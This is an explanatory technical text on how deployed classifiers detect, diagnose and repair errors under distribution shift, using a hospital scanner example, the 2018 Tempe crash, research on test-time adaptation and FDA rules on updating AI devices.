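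A safe stop can be dangerous too. A car that stops in its lane on a motorway may be hit from behind. To reach the hard shoulder, it must detect the traffic beside it, and if it stopped because heavy rain degraded its cameras and lidar, it must do this with the same degraded sensors. These risks should be counted in $e_F$, and every false alarm exposes the passengers to them for no benefit.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

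On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car sensed an object in time but did not respond in time. The software kept changing the label it assigned to the object, so the crash did not involve a classifier that abstained.

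The car's sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 70 km/h. Firm braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in less than 30 metres. The software labelled her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

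The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for one second, a pause Uber had built in to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. It began to slow the car and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact. The human operator, whose job was to intervene, had been looking at a phone and took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software controlled the car.

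The Safety Board found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause, and that Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of its operators were among the contributing factors. A monitor that flagged the changing labels might have raised an alarm several seconds earlier. Alerting the operator might have been enough. If not, the car would have had to slow down before the object's classification was stable.

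## Correcting the error and its cause

The hospital has to find out why the classifier misreads scans from the new machine before it can stop the errors. A low confidence score can come from patient movement, an unfamiliar scanner, an unknown disease or an image with too little information for a diagnosis, and each cause needs a different response.

### Finding the cause

| Cause | Typical evidence | Help for this patient | Change to the system |
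|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred or badly framed image | Other images from the same machine look normal | Repeat the image | Repair the machine or train its operators |
| New scanner | Rejections or errors cluster on one machine | A radiologist's reading | Harmonise the images or retrain the classifier, then set a new threshold |
| Disease outside the known classes | A specialist's diagnosis is not on the classifier's list | The specialist's diagnosis | Add the class, or keep rejecting such images |
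| Ambiguous case | Experts disagree about the same image | Another kind of test, such as a biopsy | Usually none, since training cannot add evidence that the image lacks |

In the hospital example, the image files point to the new machine, which supplies 20% of the scans but 60% of the rejections. The cause is often less obvious, because a new scanner and a rise in disease can change a classifier's answers in the same way.

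*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that separates these two causes without diagnoses for the new images. The method compares a batch of new images with reference images in three steps.

1. Compare the classifier's outputs on the two sets, and also compare image features from a second network that learned without labels.
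2. If either comparison shows a difference, use the classifier's outputs to estimate how common each disease is in the new batch.
3. Resample the reference images to match that estimate, and compare again.

If the features now match, the method attributes the change to prevalence, meaning how common the disease is. If the features still differ, the images themselves have changed. In that case, prevalence has also changed if resampling removed a difference in the outputs.

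Roschewitz and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, simulating each shift by changing the mix of patients, scanners or sites. With 500 images (250 examinations for mammograms), the method correctly identified changes of scanner or site 89% of the time on average. It identified changes in prevalence 85% of the time with 500 images, but needed about 1,000 to reach 85% when both kinds of shift occurred together. The features were essential for detecting new scanners. On mammograms, the method detected only 25% of scanner changes from the classifier's outputs alone, but at least 80% from the features of any trained network.

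Correcting for the wrong cause can add errors. Suppose a disease affects 10% of the reference patients, and the method estimates 20% in the new batch. The usual correction for a change in prevalence multiplies the odds of disease by 2.25, which raises a probability of 0.30 to 0.49. If prevalence has not changed and the new scanner is making healthy tissue look diseased, the 20% estimate is wrong and the correction adds false alarms.

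The method describes a batch of several hundred images, so it cannot show why the classifier failed on one patient. It also cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, or detect that a clinic has changed its grading scale. Records of machines, patients and protocols help with some of these problems. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) describes a monitor that tracks changes in a chest X-ray model's data so that staff can trace a drop in performance to its source.

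### Asking for a better input

The simplest way to correct for a blurred image is to obtain a sharper one. *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* (2026) lets medical vision-language models request one. The system answers if it can, requests clarification if the input is corrupted, and abstains if the case itself is uncertain. A small network estimates reliability from the model's internal features.

The test covered four models on chest X-rays, CT scans and retinal photographs, and included corrupted images, noisy text and images paired with the wrong text. Entropy was only weakly related to whether an answer was right. The small network improved the AUROC by up to 6 to 8 points over entropy-based scores, and needed fewer than 500 labelled examples to adapt. The higher AUROC is evidence of better ranking, but the abstract does not report how many errors a clearer input corrected.

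A model must detect that an image is unusable before it can request a better one. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) tested whether MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, would diagnose 200 skin images in which the lesion had been masked. The model abstained on 12% of them and tended to answer basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When prompted to describe the image before diagnosing, it abstained on 72%. The test used only masked images, so it does not show whether the longer prompt also causes needless abstentions on good ones.

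Repeating a rejected image also makes the rule more likely to accept an error. In the hospital example, the rule accepts 45 of the 100 scans that the classifier misreads. Suppose the classifier misreads every scan of one patient, and the rule accepts each scan independently with a probability of 45%. If the hospital repeats a rejected scan once, the chance that the rule accepts a misread scan rises to 70%. The hospital should therefore calibrate its threshold on the whole procedure, including repeats. In practice, a second scan from the same unfamiliar machine will probably get the same wrong label and a similar score, so repeating the scan would achieve little.

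Sometimes the original image contains more evidence than the model has used. *Selective "Selective Prediction"* (Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReCoVERR, which uses a language model to generate further questions about an image when the first answer has low confidence. If enough confident answers to these questions support the first answer, the system gives it instead of abstaining. On everyday photographs, this let three models answer up to 20% more questions without lowering accuracy. The method reduces false alarms but does not correct wrong answers.

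### Replacing a doubtful answer

A system can replace the answer itself if it has other evidence. Swarup and Hiremath (2026), in *PRISM*, divide this process into five stages.

1. **Detect.** A second classifier estimates the risk $r$ that the prediction is wrong.
2. **Diagnose.** The system combines the input, the prediction and $r$ into a description of the situation.
3. **Correct.** It finds the 50 most similar past cases and proposes the outcome that wins a vote among them, with closer cases counting more.
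4. **Verify.** It computes a score $v$ for how well the evidence supports the proposal, based on the strength of the vote and the distance to the past cases, among other things.
5. **Decide.** It keeps the original prediction if $r$ is low, uses the proposal if $r$ is high and $v$ is high enough, and otherwise abstains.

Swarup and Hiremath tested PRISM only on cricket, using the state of play in the second innings to predict the winners of Indian Premier League matches. They report that PRISM answered 88.5% of cases and got 82.4% of those right, while the best ordinary model got 70.2% of all cases right. If both results come from the same test, PRISM was right in 72.9% of all cases. This is 2.7 percentage points more than the ordinary model, so at least 2.7% of all cases must have been successful corrections.

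Other figures in the paper do not fit this reading. On the 2025 matches, PRISM answered only about 57% of cases, with 86.2% accuracy on answered cases against 80.8% for the baseline. Its correct answers therefore made up about 49% of all cases, and abstention alone could explain the improvement. The paper defines rates for errors corrected and for correct predictions made wrong, but reports neither, so the benefit of the correction stage is unknown.

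The method would also have trouble with a new scanner. The 50 most similar past scans would all come from the old machine, and they could resemble the new scan in the feature that misled the classifier.

Jeffrey, RajKumar and colleagues (2025), in *Inference time correction based on confidence and uncertainty*, report results on medical images for a method meant for networks that miss a disease because their training data contained few examples of it. The method computes the network's average confidence and average entropy on the validation images it classifies as normal. In use, it changes "normal" to "diseased" whenever confidence is below the first average and entropy is above the second.

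With two classes, the entropy condition is redundant. Entropy is a concave function of confidence, so any image with below-average confidence also has above-average entropy. The method therefore just lowers the probability at which the network reports disease. If the average confidence is 0.9, the network reports disease whenever the predicted probability of disease is above 0.1.

The table shows the effect of this on brain CT images, with bleeding as the disease. The second row applies the first row's rates to a more realistic mix.

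| Network and test images | Errors fixed | Right answers made wrong | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few bleeds in training; 800 images with bleeding, 800 without | 184 | 94 | 81.9% | 87.6% |
| Same network; 50 images with bleeding, 950 without | about 12 | about 112 | 97.2% | 87.2% |
| Balanced training data; 800 with bleeding, 800 without | 35 | 125 | 93.8% | 88.1% |

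The accuracy gain in the first row depends on half the test images showing bleeding, and it disappears when fewer than about a third do. In the second row, where 5% of images show bleeding, as in the training data, the correction causes nearly ten false alarms for every extra bleed it finds. This may still be worthwhile in an emergency department, because a missed bleed can be fatal. Jeffrey and colleagues make a similar argument. But the method reduces missed bleeds by adding false alarms, and the hospital should decide how many false alarms to accept for each extra bleed found based on the consequences of each error there, as in Chow's rule.

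Detecting doubtful predictions usually does not justify changing them. When there are two possible labels, switching every prediction in a group reduces errors only if more than half are wrong. The hospital's rule rejects 150 scans, of which the classifier misread 55. Switching all 150 labels would fix those 55 errors and create 95 new ones.

### Making new images look like old ones

Harmonisation changes the input instead of the classifier. The simplest form shifts and rescales the brightness of the new machine's images so that their average and spread match the old machine's. Roschewitz and colleagues note that harmonisation works well when the scanner has changed but fails when prevalence has changed.

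Suppose, for example, that diseased tissue has a brightness of 120, healthy tissue has a brightness of 100, and the classifier labels anything above 110 as diseased. At the old site, 10% of patients have the disease, so the average brightness is 102. A specialist clinic uses the same scanner, but 80% of its patients have the disease, so its average is 116. Matching the clinic's average to the old site's subtracts 14 from the brightness of every image. Diseased tissue drops to 106, so the classifier labels all the clinic's patients as healthy.

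Some networks make a similar adjustment in their normalisation layers, which rescale features by an average and spread learned in training. Developers can recompute both values from each new batch, but an unusual mix of patients in the batch can distort this adjustment too.

### Adapting the classifier while it is in use

Test-time adaptation updates the classifier on unlabelled inputs as they arrive. The best-known method is *Tent* (2020), which adjusts the normalisation layers to minimise the entropy of the predictions. On ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with noise, blur and other corruptions, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputing the normalisation averages alone.

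This is a real improvement in the classifier, but it interferes with a rejection rule that uses entropy or MSP. For two classes, let $d$ be the difference between the larger and the smaller logit and $p$ the probability of the predicted class. The entropy then changes with $d$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial d} = -d\,p\,(1-p).$$

This is negative for every positive $d$, so lowering the entropy widens the gap in favour of whichever class is already ahead. The formula does not include the true label, so a wrong prediction gains confidence just as a right one does. The effect is strongest at a confidence of about 0.82. If adaptation doubles the gap for an image at 0.82, its confidence rises to 0.954, enough to pass a threshold of 0.95.

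Experiments confirm the overconfidence. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, ran Tent on CIFAR-10 images with added noise and found that the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, tripled. It kept rising with further updates, although the type of noise stayed the same. On ImageNet-C, *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports a calibration error of 5.3% before adaptation and 12.6% after Tent. The paper's method, which preserves the order of predictions between more and less degraded versions of an image, kept the error to 8.7%. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) isolates the effect in vision-language models by examining images whose predicted label stays the same, so a rise in confidence cannot reflect a better answer.

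These studies measure calibration, not ranking, so the evidence that adaptation makes a fixed threshold unreliable is stronger than the evidence that it destroys the ranking. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, found that a single threshold did not work throughout adaptation because methods such as Tent reduce the model's uncertainty over time. They therefore chose a new threshold after each update, using 1,000 labelled images from the original source. The model's uncertainty could then reveal large increases in error for most adaptation methods, but not for those that adapt only the final layer, for which distance in feature space worked better.

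Adaptation can also fail completely. A classifier that gives every image the same label with full confidence has zero entropy, the lowest value Tent's objective can reach. When Schirmer and colleagues made Tent's updates too large, the classifier assigned every image to one class within a few steps. A rejection rule based on entropy could then accept every image. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes a safeguard called SHOT, which rewards variety among the predictions in a batch as well as confidence. However, in a screening programme where 99% of scans are healthy, rewarding variety could push the classifier towards false alarms.

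Researchers have tried several ways to keep confidence meaningful:

- EATA learns only from inputs it considers reliable, according to *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), and OSTTA leaves out inputs whose confidence falls after adaptation. Confident errors may still pass such filters.
- Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*, raise confidence only when predictions on altered versions of the same image agree. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) replaces entropy with an objective based on energy, and reports that calibration improves during adaptation.
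- Nam and colleagues leave the adaptation alone and compute a new score. They randomly alter the averages and spreads of early features, which mostly carry style such as contrast, and count how often the label stays the same. This lowered calibration error by an average of 13 percentage points compared with standard calibration methods. An unknown lesion that closely resembles a known one could still keep its wrong label in every version.

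Schirmer and colleagues call adaptation a temporary solution and pair it with an alarm that signals when the model needs retraining. The alarm needs no labels from the new data. For ordinary errors, it relies on the estimate

$$\text{error rate} \ge P_{\text{new}}(\text{flagged}) - P_{\text{old}}(\text{flagged and right}),$$

where "flagged" means that the uncertainty is above the threshold. The full method averages over time and allows for chance. In their tests, which included satellite images from later years, it raised alarms soon after large rises in error and stayed silent when the rise was tolerable.

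The estimate assumes that false alarms do not increase much on the new data, and the hospital example violates this assumption. The rule flags 45% of the new machine's scans, and 4.4% of the old machine's scans are flagged even though the classifier read them correctly. The formula gives an error rate of at least 40.6%, but the true rate is 30%. It would still give 40.6% if the classifier had read all the new scans correctly. Checking the assumption requires labels for the new machine's scans.

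### The errors that nobody labels

Retraining on labelled scans from the new machine is the most direct repair. Radiologists have already read all 150 rejected scans and found that the classifier was wrong on 55, so these scans can be used for retraining, but they include none of the 45 silent failures. If the classifier labels a certain type of harmless lesion malignant with high confidence, the rejection rule never sends those lesions to a radiologist, and retraining on rejected scans provides no examples to correct the mistake.

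Adding the accepted scans with the classifier's own answers as labels would be worse. On the new machine, 30 of the 110 accepted answers are wrong, so the classifier would learn from labels with a 27% error rate.

A random audit of accepted scans can find errors that the rejection rule misses. Auditing 85 of the 850 accepted scans should uncover 4 or 5 of the 45 errors, and the chance of finding none is below 1%. An audit of this size is enough to show that a problem exists, but it gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If it finds 5 errors, the 95% interval for selective risk runs from about 2% to 13%.

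The hospital can use the same number of readings better by sampling each machine separately.

| Audit of 85 accepted scans | Old machine | New machine | Expected errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to accepted scans | 74 scans, 1.5 errors | 11 scans, 3 errors | 4.5 |
| Split about evenly | 42 scans, 0.9 errors | 43 scans, 11.7 errors | 12.6 |

The hospital finds nearly three times as many errors with the even split. To estimate the overall selective risk from it, the hospital has to weight each machine's result by its number of accepted scans. It must also choose each machine's scans at random, because picking those with the lowest confidence would again miss the confident errors.

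An audit directly helps only the patients in the sample, but it helps others if it leads to action. Once it shows that about a quarter of the new machine's accepted readings are wrong, radiologists can read the rest of the 110 scans and find all 30 errors there. They should read audited scans without seeing the classifier's answer, so that it cannot mislead them.

The audit adds 85 readings to the 150 that rejection already requires, an increase of more than half. A hospital that bought the classifier to save time may be reluctant to do the extra readings, but without them it cannot know how many errors the rule accepts. Sometimes the audit reveals a repair that takes less work than retraining, such as referring every "diseased" answer in the retinopathy example.

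### Checking that the repair worked

A retrained classifier should be tested on scans from the new machine that were not used to retrain it or choose its settings. No patient should have scans in both the training and test sets. The audited scans can be used for training or testing, but not both.

The retrained network also needs testing on scans from the old machine, because a network can lose accuracy on familiar data when it learns from new data. Suppose retraining reduces errors in 200 scans from the new machine from 60 to 20, but raises errors in 800 scans from the old one from 40 to 64. Total errors fall from 100 to 84, even though patients scanned on the old machine are worse off.

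Running both versions on the same scans and counting the answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong shows more than comparing the two error rates. The rise of 24 errors on the old machine might mean that 10 patients' wrong answers were corrected and 34 patients' right answers became wrong. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split this uneven among 44 changed answers would occur less than once in a thousand tests.

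The rejection rule then needs a new threshold, since the retrained network's scores may not be comparable to the old ones. The developers need to freeze the classifier and the score first, then choose the threshold on a calibration set, and finally measure coverage and selective risk on a third set. A system that adapts after every batch keeps changing, so a certificate for one version does not cover the next. It needs continual monitoring, or limits on how much it may change from a version that has passed its tests.

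### Updating a regulated medical device

In the United States, a hospital or manufacturer cannot always release a retrained classifier as soon as it passes these tests. A change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of an authorised medical device generally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since a 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can make planned updates without a new submission if the FDA has already authorised a predetermined change control plan that covers them.

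The FDA issued its final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it against criteria fixed beforehand, and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and describes how the manufacturer will control those risks.

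A plan could cover retraining a scan classifier for additional scanners, if it names that change and specifies the tests. It could allow one update for all hospitals or different versions for different sites. The device must stay within its intended use, so adding a disease to the classifier's list would probably need a new submission. The manufacturer cannot release an update under the plan if the update fails the agreed tests.

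The guidance allows both automatic and manual updates, but test-time adaptation is hard to fit within it. The manufacturer has to say in advance what will change and how it will verify each change, while a method such as Tent alters the network after every batch without labels to check the result. Periodic retraining with a fixed test is easier to describe in a plan. The manufacturer still needs hospitals to collect labelled scans for that test, including some whose predictions the rule accepted.
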